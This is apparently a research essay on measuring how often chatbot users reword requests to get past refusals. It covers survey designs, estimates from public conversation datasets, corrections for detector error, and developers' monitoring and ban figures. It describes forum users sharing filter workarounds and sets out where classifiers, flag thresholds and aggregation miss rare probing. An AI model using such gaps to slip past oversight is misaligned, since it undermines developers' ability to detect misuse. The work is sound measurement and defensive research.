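| In the past three months, did you reword or set up a request because a chatbot had refused it, or because you thought it would? | Yes, no, not sure | Share of people who may have probed |
| On about how many days did you do this? | 1, 2–5, 6–20, more than 20 | Frequency |
| Think of the last time. Was what you wanted against the chatbot's rules? | Yes, probably, no (it misunderstood me), don't know | A way to separate probing from corrected misunderstandings |
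| Did you get what you wanted? | Yes, partly, no | Success |
| Did anything happen that you thought the company should know about? | Yes, no | *p*₁ |
| At the time, did you know how to tell the company? | Yes, no | *p*₂ |
| Whom did you tell? (Choose all that apply.) | Nobody, friends or colleagues, other users online, the company through a button, the company through a form or email, someone else | Reports, and where findings go instead |
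| If you didn't tell the company, why not? | It didn't occur to me, nothing worth reporting, didn't know where, expected no reply, worried about my account, didn't want it fixed, other | Reasons |

The terms *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the first two steps in the chain from attempt to report. The survey can also give *p*₃, the decision to report, if the analyst calculates it only among people who passed both steps. *p*₄, whether the message reached the right team, has to come from another source because only the recipient can tell. The analyst should ask every respondent whom they told, because someone may press a feedback button without thinking that the company needs to know.

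Asking about the past three months is a compromise. A shorter period would be easier to remember and to compare with a developer's records, but fewer people would have anything to report. The Digital Wellness Lab also uses three months for several of its questions.

"Other users online" needs to be a separate answer option because people can easily think of posting to a forum as telling someone. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for romantic and fictional roleplay, Reddit users asked one another for ways past the filters and showed off their results. Someone replied to one success, "Wow that is amazing, how did you get it past the filter?" If a survey only asked whether they had told anyone, yes or no, the successful user could truthfully answer yes even though the developer had heard nothing.

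The answers about the last occasion give a reporting rate per person. Converting it into a rate per attempt or per conversation requires further assumptions about heavy users. Grosse and Ebert suggest that public collections of chatbot conversations could complement self-reports.

Sample size is the main practical difficulty, because reporting is probably rare. If 1% of probers report, a survey that finds 231 probers would include two or three reporters on average, and would have about a 10% chance of including none. Even if it included none, the reporting rate could still be as high as roughly 1.3% (3/231, the upper 95% limit).

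Measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 probers. At the 2024 rates, finding that many would require screening more than 15,000 adults and surveying the roughly 5,500 who use chatbots weekly. Grosse and Ebert paid each participant £0.15 for the screening and £0.75 for the main survey, so payments to participants would total about £6,400, before the panel's fees. A question about only the past three months would need more people, since fewer would have probed in that time, but weekly users would be easier to find because chatbots have spread since 2024. The study would still be cheap for the companies concerned.

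Careless answers distort an estimate more when the true figure is small. If 1% of probers really report and another 1% say they did by mistake, the survey's estimate will be twice the true reporting rate. Attention checks help, but it is better to ask everyone who claims to have reported which company they told, how, and what reply they got.

### When people may not admit it

Grosse and Ebert relied on anonymity to encourage honest answers, and 231 people admitted to having tried. Anonymity is probably enough for a question that covers gory scenes and misread requests, but it may not be enough when asking whether someone tried to get help with fraud. Two survey methods let people answer such a question without revealing what they did, but both need larger samples.

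Randomised response hides each answer behind a chance event. The respondent rolls a die that nobody else can see. On a 1 they answer "yes" whatever the truth, on a 6 they answer "no" whatever the truth, and on any other number they answer honestly. If *p* is the share of people who have really tried, then

P(yes) = 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*

Rearranging gives

*p* = (P(yes) − 1/6) / (4/6)

If 35% of people say yes, *p* = (0.350 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 27.5%. The researcher learns the overall share but can't be sure whether any individual has tried. This protects respondents only partially, because in this example someone who says yes has about a 65% chance of having tried, compared with about 7% for someone who says no.

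The die adds noise. With 900 people and honest answers, a direct question would estimate 27.5% with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

√(0.275 × 0.725 / 900) ≈ 0.015

With the die, the standard error of the "yes" share has to be divided by 4/6, which brings it to about 2.4 points:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 900) / (4/6) ≈ 0.024

To get back to 1.5 points, the researcher would need about 2,300 people.

A direct question has a smaller chance error than the die method, but its estimate is too low if some people deny what they did, so the better choice depends on how many would lie. If total error is measured by adding the squares of the chance error and the bias, the two methods break even with 900 people when denials lower the direct estimate by √(2.4² − 1.5²), or about 1.9 points. That would happen if about 7% of those who had tried said they hadn't. With 9,000 people, the chance errors shrink and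 the break-even point falls to about 0.6 points, so large surveys have more to gain from the die.

The estimate assumes that people follow the instructions, but some dislike saying "yes" to something they never did because of a die roll. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of all respondents say "no" whatever they roll. The share of "yes" answers falls from 35% to 31.5%, and the estimate falls from 27.5% to about 22%. If the survey had asked directly and a tenth of probers had lied, the estimate would have fallen only to about 25%. In an online survey, respondents should roll a real die, because the researcher could be recording the rolls of an on-screen one.

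A list experiment doesn't need a die. The researcher splits the sample at random and shows one half a list of, say, four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal" and "I have paid for a chatbot subscription". The other half sees the same four plus the sensitive one. People say only *how many* of the statements are true of them, not which ones. If the averages are 1.80 in the first half and 2.07 in the second, the difference of 0.27 means about 27% have done the sensitive thing.

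The instructions are easier to follow, but the estimate is much less precise because the number of harmless statements that are true also varies from person to person. If the count on the short list has a standard deviation of 0.9 (an invented but ordinary value), splitting 900 people in half gives a standard error of over six points. Matching the die's standard error of 2.4 points would take more than 6,000 people. The list also fails to protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, so the harmless statements need to include some that few people would claim together. The estimate is also wrong if the fifth statement changes how people answer the other four.

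Neither method is well suited to estimating the reporting rate. Most people have no reason to hide that they told a company about a problem, and the die adds too much noise to measure rare behaviour well. If the true rate is 1%, a direct question needs about 1,600 probers for a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, while the die needs about 52,000. The researcher also doesn't know who has probed, so can't ask those people whom they told.

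A sensible compromise is to ask most of the sample directly, with all the follow-up questions, and have a random subsample use the die for the sensitive question only. If the two estimates of *p* differ by more than chance would explain, the difference roughly indicates how many people are hiding an attempt. The comparison won't detect people who have forgotten an attempt or who mistook the refusal for a crash.

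## Counting attempts in conversation logs

Logs record what people typed, so a count based on them doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, as a survey does. But someone has to decide which conversations are attempts, and there can be millions of conversations, too many to read. Analysts therefore work from a sample, usually with an automated detector, and correct the count for the detector's mistakes. When attempts are rare, the final figure can depend more on that correction than on anything else.

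The procedure goes like this:

1. Fix the unit and the period, for example conversations on one product in September, and write down what counts as probing, with rulings on hard cases.
2. Draw a random sample from all the traffic, not just the flagged part.
3. Have people or a model label each sampled conversation.
4. Check some of the labels against more careful ones. This gives the labeller's sensitivity (the share of real attempts it flags) and specificity (the share of ordinary conversations it leaves unflagged).
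5. Correct the count for those errors.
6. Give an interval that covers both the luck of the sample and the uncertainty about the errors.

The sample has to be large. If 0.5% of conversations involve probing, 1,000 random conversations will contain about five cases, and a count of five is compatible with a true share from 0.16% to 1.2%.

### What the public collections show

The big developers keep their logs private, so outsiders rely on a few public collections. Most of the conversations in these collections date from 2023 and early 2024 and involve models that developers have since replaced, so the rates of probing attempts found in them can't be used as estimates for today's products.

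*ToxicChat* is the collection that comes closest to counting probing. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled people's first messages to a free demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They used software to set aside messages that were very unlikely to be toxic and labelled the rest themselves. One label, "jailbreaking", was for messages in which users deliberately trick the chatbot into toxic output, often with harmless-looking text.

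In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations from the same demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. They ran every message through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent, hateful and similar text. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched the English conversations in this dataset for wording typical of jailbreaks.

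Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the WildChat dataset by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published. They ran two toxicity detectors on the chats and counted copies of seven well-known jailbreaks that were circulating online.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) merged six conversation collections, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The smallest figure comes from *An Analysis of the Uses and Risks of Large Language Models*, for which Aharon (2025), of the security company Knostic, searched chats that people had chosen to publish.

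| Collection | Size | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10,166 first messages | Messages labelled "jailbreaking" | 1.75% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | Conversations with any flagged message | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | 1,498,473 user messages | Typical jailbreak wording | 0.43% |
| WildChat | 2,639,415 exchanges | User messages that either detector found toxic | 10.46% |
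| WildChat | 2,639,415 exchanges | Copies of seven known jailbreaks | 0.37% |
| Six collections merged | 2,224,629 conversations | Conversations with toxic user messages | 5.0% |
| Publicly shared chats | 13,455 conversations | Known jailbreak wording | 0.007% (one case) |

The highest share is more than a thousand times the lowest, and much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers counted. The three largest figures measure toxic text, which is a poor stand-in for probing. Zheng and colleagues call any conversation with a flagged user message a jailbreak "attempt" and any conversation with a flagged reply a "success". By that count, 95% of the attempts on one version of Vicuna succeeded, compared with 6% on Llama-2, which its developer had trained to refuse. If a model almost never refuses, most of the users counted as attempting a jailbreak probably just asked for something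 and got it.

Another problem with the 5% from the merged collections is that most of the conversations it counts don't meet the study's own definition of jailbreaking. Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as a conversation that produces harmful content, whatever the user intended, but in 73,941 of their 110,229 jailbreak conversations only the user's side scored as toxic. Without those, the share would be 1.6%. Their scheme also counts a polite request that got a harmful answer as normal, although many jailbreaks are polite.

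### Who is in each collection

The people who used the free demos weren't typical customers. Neither WildChat nor the Vicuna site required an account, so nobody risked losing one. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used a later WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations. They suspect that WildChat's users are more technical than average and perhaps keener to stay hidden while running disallowed prompts. They say the skew is nearly impossible to measure because companies hide most of the data needed for a comparison.

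Chatbot Arena attracted people who wanted to test models, and Zeng and colleagues warn against reading its rates as those of ordinary products. They also found that audiences differed widely between models. The moderation tool flagged 0.20% of opening messages to one model as harassment or hate, and 7.03% of those to another. After the models had replied, the range was much narrower (0.34% to 2.26%). Harassment isn't probing, and people may have adapted what they wrote to the model they had picked. Still, if two models on the same sites can differ this much at the first message, a rate from one product is a weak guide to another.

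Two of the six merged collections come from contests at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where participants came to break the models. Creo and colleagues read a sample of conversations from these contests and from ShareGPT, a site for sharing chats, and found that most weren't jailbreak attempts. People asked general questions or tested what the system could do, possibly to prepare for an attempt. The contests supplied under 4% of the merged conversations, while LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat supplied 89%, so the 5% figure mostly describes the free demos.

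Forums have a different bias, since people post what they think other members will enjoy. The screenshots from the Korean fan forum are therefore very weak evidence of how often the chatbot's users tested it.

Selection works in the opposite direction in Knostic's figure. Aharon found one jailbreak in 13,455 shared chats, 80% of which were about learning and education. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of all chats involve probing, and that people publish one in 1,000 ordinary chats but only one in 100,000 chats with probing. About 0.01% of published chats would then involve probing, close to what Aharon found. Aharon argues that people leave out conversations that could embarrass them and that private ones may look quite different. The search also used a list of about 15 known patterns, and nobody measured how many jailbreaks it missed.

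So the rate for an ordinary commercial product probably falls between the 0.007% found in the published chats and the 1.75% found in the free demos, a range too wide to be useful. A developer with its own logs can estimate its rate far more precisely, provided it accounts properly for its detector's errors.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Call the true share of probing conversations π. The detector's flags come from two groups. It flags a share of the real attempts equal to its sensitivity, and it wrongly flags a share of the ordinary conversations equal to 1 − specificity. So

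flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in π gives

flagged share = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and rearranging gives

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that label text.

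Take 100,000 conversations with a true share of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Ordinary | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| **Total** | **1,445** | **98,555** | **100,000** |

The detector flags 1.445% of conversations, nearly three times the true share, and only 31% of its flags are right. It makes a mistake on just 1% of ordinary conversations, but there are 199 of those for every real attempt. The formula recovers the truth:

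(0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.5%

This only works if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the analyst believes it is 99.5%:

(0.01445 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.00945 / 0.895 ≈ 1.06%

An error of half a percentage point in specificity has doubled the estimate. If the analyst instead believes specificity is 98.5%, the formula gives a slightly negative rate, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a different purpose, sets such results to zero, but a zero obtained that way doesn't mean there was no probing. Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate much less here. Assuming sensitivity is 80% when it is 90% moves the estimate from 0.50% to 0.56%.

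The correction hardly matters when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports security weaknesses in 26.1% of a set of add-ons for AI agents, and correcting for a specificity of 94.2% raised the figure only to 26.5%. In the 0.5% example, the same specificity would produce almost 5,800 false flags alongside the 450 correct ones.

A few hundred labelled conversations are too few to estimate specificity precisely enough. If the true value is 99% and the analyst estimates it from 1,000 ordinary conversations, the uncertainty in that estimate alone adds a margin of about ±0.7 percentage points to a corrected share of 0.5%. With 10,000 conversations, the margin is still ±0.2 points.

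*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a detector misses most attempts. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 10.5% of the jailbreaking messages and Google's Perspective tool caught 1.2%. With a sensitivity near 10%, the correction's denominator is about 0.1 at best, so any error in the numerator grows at least tenfold. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the extreme case, an AI judge that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations, and concludes that the true rate can't be inferred from a flag rate near zero. It also points out that a sensitivity measured per type of failure can't correct a share measured per message, because the units differ.

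The formula also assumes that the detector performs as well on live traffic as it did in testing. If the test set consisted of famous jailbreaks copied from forums, the measured sensitivity will be too high for attempts such as a novelist rewording a scene three times.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged conversations

A better method is to stop relying on error rates measured elsewhere. The analyst labels a random sample of the flagged conversations and a larger random sample of the unflagged ones, then weights each by its group's share of the traffic:

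π = (flagged share × share of real attempts among the flagged) + (unflagged share × share of real attempts among the unflagged)

Suppose a developer has a million conversations with the same properties as before, so 14,450 are flagged. Its staff label 1,000 of those and find 311 real attempts. They also label 10,000 of the 985,550 unflagged ones and find five. Then

π = (0.01445 × 0.311) + (0.98555 × 0.0005) = 0.449% + 0.049% ≈ 0.50%

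The 95% interval is roughly 0.44% to 0.56%. This sample took 11,000 labels, while a simple random sample would need more than 50,000 for the same precision.

Each labelled conversation that was flagged stands for about 14 conversations in the traffic, and each one that was not flagged stands for about 99. These weights are easy to forget, and pooling the labels without them gives 316 attempts in 11,000 conversations, or 2.9%. That rate is nearly six times too high because flagged conversations make up a much larger share of the sample than of the traffic.

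The unflagged sample has to be larger because the unflagged group is so big that even a low rate of missed attempts adds up. If the staff had labelled only 1,000 unflagged conversations, they would most likely have found no attempts. The missed share could still have been as high as about 0.3%, which would put the total anywhere from 0.45% to 0.75%.

Zeng and colleagues had this problem on a larger scale. They checked 29 messages that neither of their detectors had flagged, and four were cases they were looking for (insults, threats and sexual pressure as well as jailbreaks). If those 29 were typical, the detectors missed between 80,000 and 440,000 cases, while flagging about 74,000 messages in total. Their jailbreak figure falls from 0.43% to 0.35% after correction, but the correction only removes wrong flags and doesn't add missed jailbreaks.

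Pinterest uses a more refined version to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which every item has some chance of selection, and that chance rises with the item's views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of the labels. The calculation then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so that risky items don't count for too much. For the same number of labels, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one based on views alone.

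Weighting the sample too heavily by risk score can make the estimate less precise. In the team's simulation, using the score in the ordinary way narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the ordinary version. With weights that steep, a few items with a tiny chance of selection can dominate the result.

Dobi and colleagues also found that, across policies, the measured share correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Pinterest users can report other people's posts, but in a private chat, usually only the person who made an attempt could report it, so the correlation is probably even weaker for probing.

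A chatbot company could apply the same method to conversations instead of posts. The main obstacle is privacy, since labelling unflagged conversations means reading the chats of people who mostly did nothing wrong. If staff can't open such chats by default, as under Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, a language model would have to do most of the labelling. People would still need to check a sample, perhaps drawn from users who have agreed to have their chats read.

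*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation thousands of times on resampled data. Each round also draws new values for sensitivity and specificity, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. With chat logs, the analyst should resample whole accounts rather than single conversations, because one person's conversations resemble each other and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

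### Disagreements over labels

All of this assumes that the careful labels are right, but people disagree about what they are labelling. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a system for applying moderation policies, includes an audit of disputed ToxicChat labels. Many of the disputes arose because one side judged what the user wanted and the other judged whether the answer did harm. If the chatbot refused an attempt, the first side would call it a violation and the second would call it harmless. A count of probing should include refused attempts, so labellers should judge the user's messages first and record separately whether the attempt worked.

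Many of the doubtful cases are requests for fiction. Deshmukh and colleagues classified 43.5% of the English story requests in WildChat as explicit (sexual, fetish or body-humour content), compared with 8.5% of all the English prompts they examined. The models refused about 23% of the explicit requests. The rest may have included some jailbreaks, but a writer who asks plainly for a sex scene and gets one hasn't necessarily tried to get round a safeguard, and a toxicity detector flags both kinds of request. In the original WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual, so the 10.46% in the table probably reflects erotica more than probing.

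Research also makes attempts harder to count. Somebody who submits a jailbreak to see whether it works is probing, even if the purpose is a safety paper, but pasting one in to have it translated or classified doesn't count. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to check 74 jailbreak flags, instructing it to reject quoted text, fiction, code, translation and classification tasks. It kept 61 of them, but the human check of its work didn't cover jailbreaks.

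When few messages are toxic, labellers can agree on most of them by chance. Lin and colleagues report 96% agreement on a trial set in which 7% of messages were toxic. Two people who each called a random 7% of messages toxic would agree about 87% of the time. If the 96% is an average over pairs of labellers, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7, which is good but still allows a lot of disagreement about the rare cases that matter.

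A developer can't always tell whether a case is an attempt, so it should let labellers answer "clear", "possible" or "no", and publish the share of cases counted as attempts with and without the possible ones. If those two figures are 0.3% and 0.9%, a narrow interval around either would overstate the precision.

### Attempts spread over conversations, and scripts

Detectors often score one message at a time, and ToxicChat contains only first messages. That is enough to catch the many people who arrive with a jailbreak ready to paste. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped similar story prompts in WildChat into families, each starting from one original prompt. Of the first jailbreak prompts in these families, 83.1% were the original prompt itself, so most people hadn't waited for a refusal. But the novelist's attempt consists of a refusal followed by a reworded request. Each message looks innocent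 without the other, so the labeller has to see the whole exchange.

Sometimes an exchange is spread across several conversations. When Deshmukh and colleagues matched edited prompts to the earlier prompts they most resembled, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. Most of these edits were ordinary changes to stories, but probing also produces edited prompts in separate conversations. After a sensitive prompt was refused, the next prompt was an exact resend 17% of the time, compared with 8% after an answer.

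A developer can count related requests from one account, say within a day, as a single episode. Public collections don't identify accounts. WildChat has only scrambled internet addresses, and one person may use several. Deshmukh and colleagues merged addresses that had sent near-identical prompts, which risks treating strangers who pasted the same text as one person. One of their merged "users" accounted for 5,560 of the 24,291 families, while the typical one had a single family. A rate per conversation from such data may largely reflect one very busy person or one popular prompt.

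The gap between the number of people and the number of messages is just as wide for copied jailbreaks. The most common of the seven that Zhao and colleagues counted appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 addresses. All seven came from at most 1,297 of the 204,736 addresses, or 0.6%. That is far below the roughly 28% of weekly users who said in the survey that they had tried to get round a refusal, presumably because most of those people reworded a request and never pasted a famous prompt.

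Scripts inflate the count further. Zheng and colleagues noticed groups of near-identical messages that somebody may have submitted in batches, and left the clean-up for later work. In the English part of the same data, the 6,403 messages with jailbreak wording contained only 2,199 different texts. Deleting every duplicate would undercount attempts, because 500 people who each paste the same text have made 500 attempts. Where accounts exist, it makes more sense to remove repeats only within each account and to count the developer's own test traffic separately. Traffic from business customers is harder to sort, since one account may carry messages from both an automated test suite and thousands of people.

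## Monitoring by developers and what their published figures show

Unlike outside researchers, developers can search their current traffic, most of it tied to accounts, for attempts that nobody reported. Little of what they find becomes public, and most of that is a by-product of enforcement, such as the number of accounts they banned. Readers need to know how developers find attempts to judge how such a number relates to probing.

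### Scoring messages and replies

Developers usually start with classifiers, models that score text for signs of a particular kind of breach. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers made by prompting Claude or training it further. Several can run on one conversation at once, each checking for a different harm. In 2024, OpenAI applied a specially trained version of its moderation tool in places including shared ChatGPT conversations and GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a purpose).

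A developer can score the user's messages, the model's replies or both. The replies matter more for preventing harm, but a count of probing also needs the user's messages, because a refused attempt usually ends in a harmless reply. Scoring both takes more computing time but helps the developer notice mistakes. If a harmful reply follows a message that looked innocent, either the classifier missed an attempt or the model produced harmful content without being asked for it.

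The developer also has to set the score at which its system flags a message. A low threshold catches more attempts but produces more wrong flags, which can easily outnumber the real cases when probing is rare. Users may complain when a wrong flag harms their account, but nobody complains about a missed attempt, so a developer that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will tend to miss more and more attempts. To find out what it is missing, it has to read some unflagged conversations or regularly run test conversations with known answers through the system. OpenAI says that human raters periodically review its systems' output.

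Improving a classifier also changes the number of flags. In September 2024, OpenAI announced a new moderation model that scored 42% better on an internal test, with much of the gain in languages other than English. If flags in Spanish rose that autumn, the new model could have caused the rise even if what Spanish speakers typed hadn't changed.

### Grouping flags by account

A single flag is weak evidence against a user, so developers also look at the account's history. OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns users that they could lose their accounts. If the misuse continues, the company may block access to one service or terminate the account. People typically review the individual violations that could lead to termination.

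The main choice is how many flags to require and over what period. In an invented example, four users each have 20 conversations in a month. The table excludes wrong flags on the two probers' other conversations.

| User | Chance of at least one flag | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, 1% of conversations wrongly flagged | 18% | 0.1% |
| Horror writer, 15% wrongly flagged | 96% | 60% |
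| Persistent prober, five attempts, each with a 60% chance of a flag | 99% | 68% |
| One-time prober, one attempt with a 60% chance of a flag | 60% | 0% |

Counting only accounts with at least three flags excludes almost every ordinary user and still includes two-thirds of persistent probers. It also includes the horror writer nearly as often, because the classifier repeatedly makes the same mistake about the same person. The threshold excludes one-time probers. About half of the probers in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried only once, so a count of accounts with repeated flags could miss them.

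A longer period for counting flags brings in people who probe only occasionally, but the developer has to keep the flags for longer, and wrong flags have more time to accumulate. The company learns from successful appeals that the rule is too strict, but it may not learn that the rule is too lenient until an investigator finds a serious case and discovers old flags on the account that nobody followed up.

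### Clio and summaries of many conversations

Classifiers are built to detect harms that somebody has already thought of. To find others, Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which sorts large numbers of conversations into groups so that staff can see what people are doing without reading the chats.

Claude first reads each conversation and answers a few set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software turns the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups the nearby ones. Claude gives each group a title and a short description and arranges the groups under broader headings. It has instructions to leave out private details at each stage. Clio also drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and Claude does a final check for any remaining identifying details.

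The team tested the grouping on 19,476 artificial conversations that it had generated in several languages, with known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to learn what people mostly use a chatbot for, but not to estimate a rate of 0.5%, because the 6% of errors could outnumber the real cases. Artificial conversations are also probably tidier than real ones.

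Clio has been more useful for finding problems than for counting them. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a breach, but the pattern was visible once Clio grouped them. Comparing Clio's groups with the classifiers' flags also showed that the classifiers had missed some real breaches and had wrongly flagged other conversations, such as questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

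The privacy protection also removes rare behaviour from the results. If the minimum group size is 50 accounts (an invented figure), a method that 30 people use may never appear, or may be counted within a broad group such as "help with fiction". A developer can lower the minimum to see more, but this increases the risk of exposing somebody. It can test the setting by adding known numbers of artificial attempts and checking how many are needed for a group to appear.

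### Investigators and public forums

Human investigators can follow one case across several accounts and compare it with material from outside the company. OpenAI has used them to monitor particular services for particular harms, including activity that could help people commit fraud. Their findings depend on what they are assigned to investigate. If a company assigns ten people to fraud and none to harassment, it will find more fraud, and its case files won't show which is more common.

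Investigations also change the automated systems. After studying accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and widened the range of behaviour its detectors cover. As a result, later flags will include more cases like those already investigated.

Public forums are an easier source of leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists public sources among the places where the company learns of worrying activity. When a jailbreak is circulating, a developer can search its logs for copies and count the accounts that sent them, much as Zhao and colleagues did in WildChat. The developer has to decide how closely a message must match, because exact matching misses edited copies and loose matching includes people who were quoting the text or asking for a translation.

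Such a search can find people who used the method before the company had heard of it, but not methods that nobody has posted. A list of known texts also goes out of date quickly, which has probably happened if matches fall towards zero while people on the forum still report success. If the forum has gone quiet too, a fix may have worked, or the discussion may have moved somewhere private.

### The privacy objection

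Most people whose chats a developer scans have done nothing wrong. They may have asked about an illness, a divorce or their employer's plans, and a wrong flag can lead a stranger to read the conversation. Some may stop asking such questions once they know somebody could read them. A stored conversation can also reach people outside the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These figures count requests received, so OpenAI may have handed over less than was requested.

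Developers can reply that aggregation, access limits and short retention reduce the exposure. Clio groups chats so that staff can study behaviour without opening them. Access rules such as Anthropic's for its most capable models limit who can read a chat that needs closer review. Deleting logs after 30 days reduces what a thief or a government can obtain.

Aggregation, access limits and retention limits all make unreported probing harder to count. Aggregation hides rare cases, and access limits make it harder to check whether a flag was right. If conversations are deleted after 30 days, a developer that learns on 1 September of a method in use since June can search only the conversations from August.

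These measures do not fully answer the objection. Clio's software still reads every conversation it summarises, which should not satisfy anyone who objects to any reading of private chats. But the objection has less force against estimating how common probing is than against enforcement, because an estimate can come from a small random sample with the names removed, while a company has to identify an account to ban it.

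### What 11.4 million bans count

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It has published the same three measures since the second half of 2024, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
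|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The first column shouldn't be read as a count of people who probed, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons. The reasons it lists include repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country can lose the account without having tested any restriction on what Claude will say. Anthropic doesn't publish how many bans fall under each reason.

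The stated grounds for bans have also changed. Anthropic (2025) cited only violations of the usage policy for the bans of late 2024. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) added violations of the consumer and commercial terms and the policy on supported regions. The company may have been banning people for those reasons all along and only later stated them. If not, the rows of the table don't count quite the same thing.

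The number of bans also isn't the number of people banned, since someone running a spam operation may open hundreds of accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three-quarters of the 11.4 million bans had nothing to do with probing and that each person behind the rest held five accounts. The rest would then represent 570,000 people. If only half the bans were unrelated and each person held 1.5 accounts on average, they would represent 3.8 million people. Anthropic has published nothing that rules out either figure.

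The count of banned accounts also misses many probers. A novelist who rewords one request and gets the scene will probably never be banned for it. Others may probe for months without being flagged, or stop after a warning.

Anthropic does not explain the jump in 2026. More users, mass registration by scripts, stricter rules or a better detector could each have contributed. The share of bans that people appealed hardly changed, but reviewers overturned the ban in about one in ten appeals, up from one in thirty. A less accurate detector or more lenient reviewers could explain that increase.

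Reversals don't give the error rate for all bans. If the reviewers were right, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of the total. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the ones that people did appeal, the number would be about 1.2 million. The truth is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal and scripts have none. But some innocent users will have just opened another account or gone to a competitor. (Appeals can also concern bans from an earlier period, so the columns don't match up exactly.)

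A random sample of banned accounts, sorted by the reason for the ban, would be much more informative. With a sample of 1,000, Anthropic could estimate the share that involved probing to within about three percentage points.

### How much a total depends on the detector

Anthropic's child-safety figures do show which method found what. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC):

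| How Anthropic found the material, or what it reported | Reports |
|---|---|
| Hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known material | 12,614 |
| A classifier for material not in the database | 2,018 |
| Other reports, such as grooming or imminent risk to a child | 193 |
| Not explained by the published categories | 254 |
| **Total** | **15,079** |

Without the classifier, the total would have been about 13% lower, even if users had uploaded exactly the same material. A company with only the classifier might have reported a small fraction of the total or most of it, depending on how much of the known material the classifier would also have recognised. The published figures don't include that overlap.

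A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) described only hash matching and counted 613 pieces of content. That number isn't directly comparable with 15,079, partly because the later figure is a count of reports. OpenAI warns that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that one report may cover several pieces.

These figures can't be used to estimate how common probing is, since someone may upload illegal material without trying to get round any refusal. But counts of probing also depend on the detection method. A search for copies of known jailbreaks finds only what is already on a list, as hash matching does, and if a developer adds a classifier for new ones, its total will rise.

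### User notices under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services handle illegal content, requires companies to publish figures on their moderation. The standard templates list notices from users and other outsiders separately from actions the company took on its own initiative. The ratio of the two is not necessarily a reporting rate.

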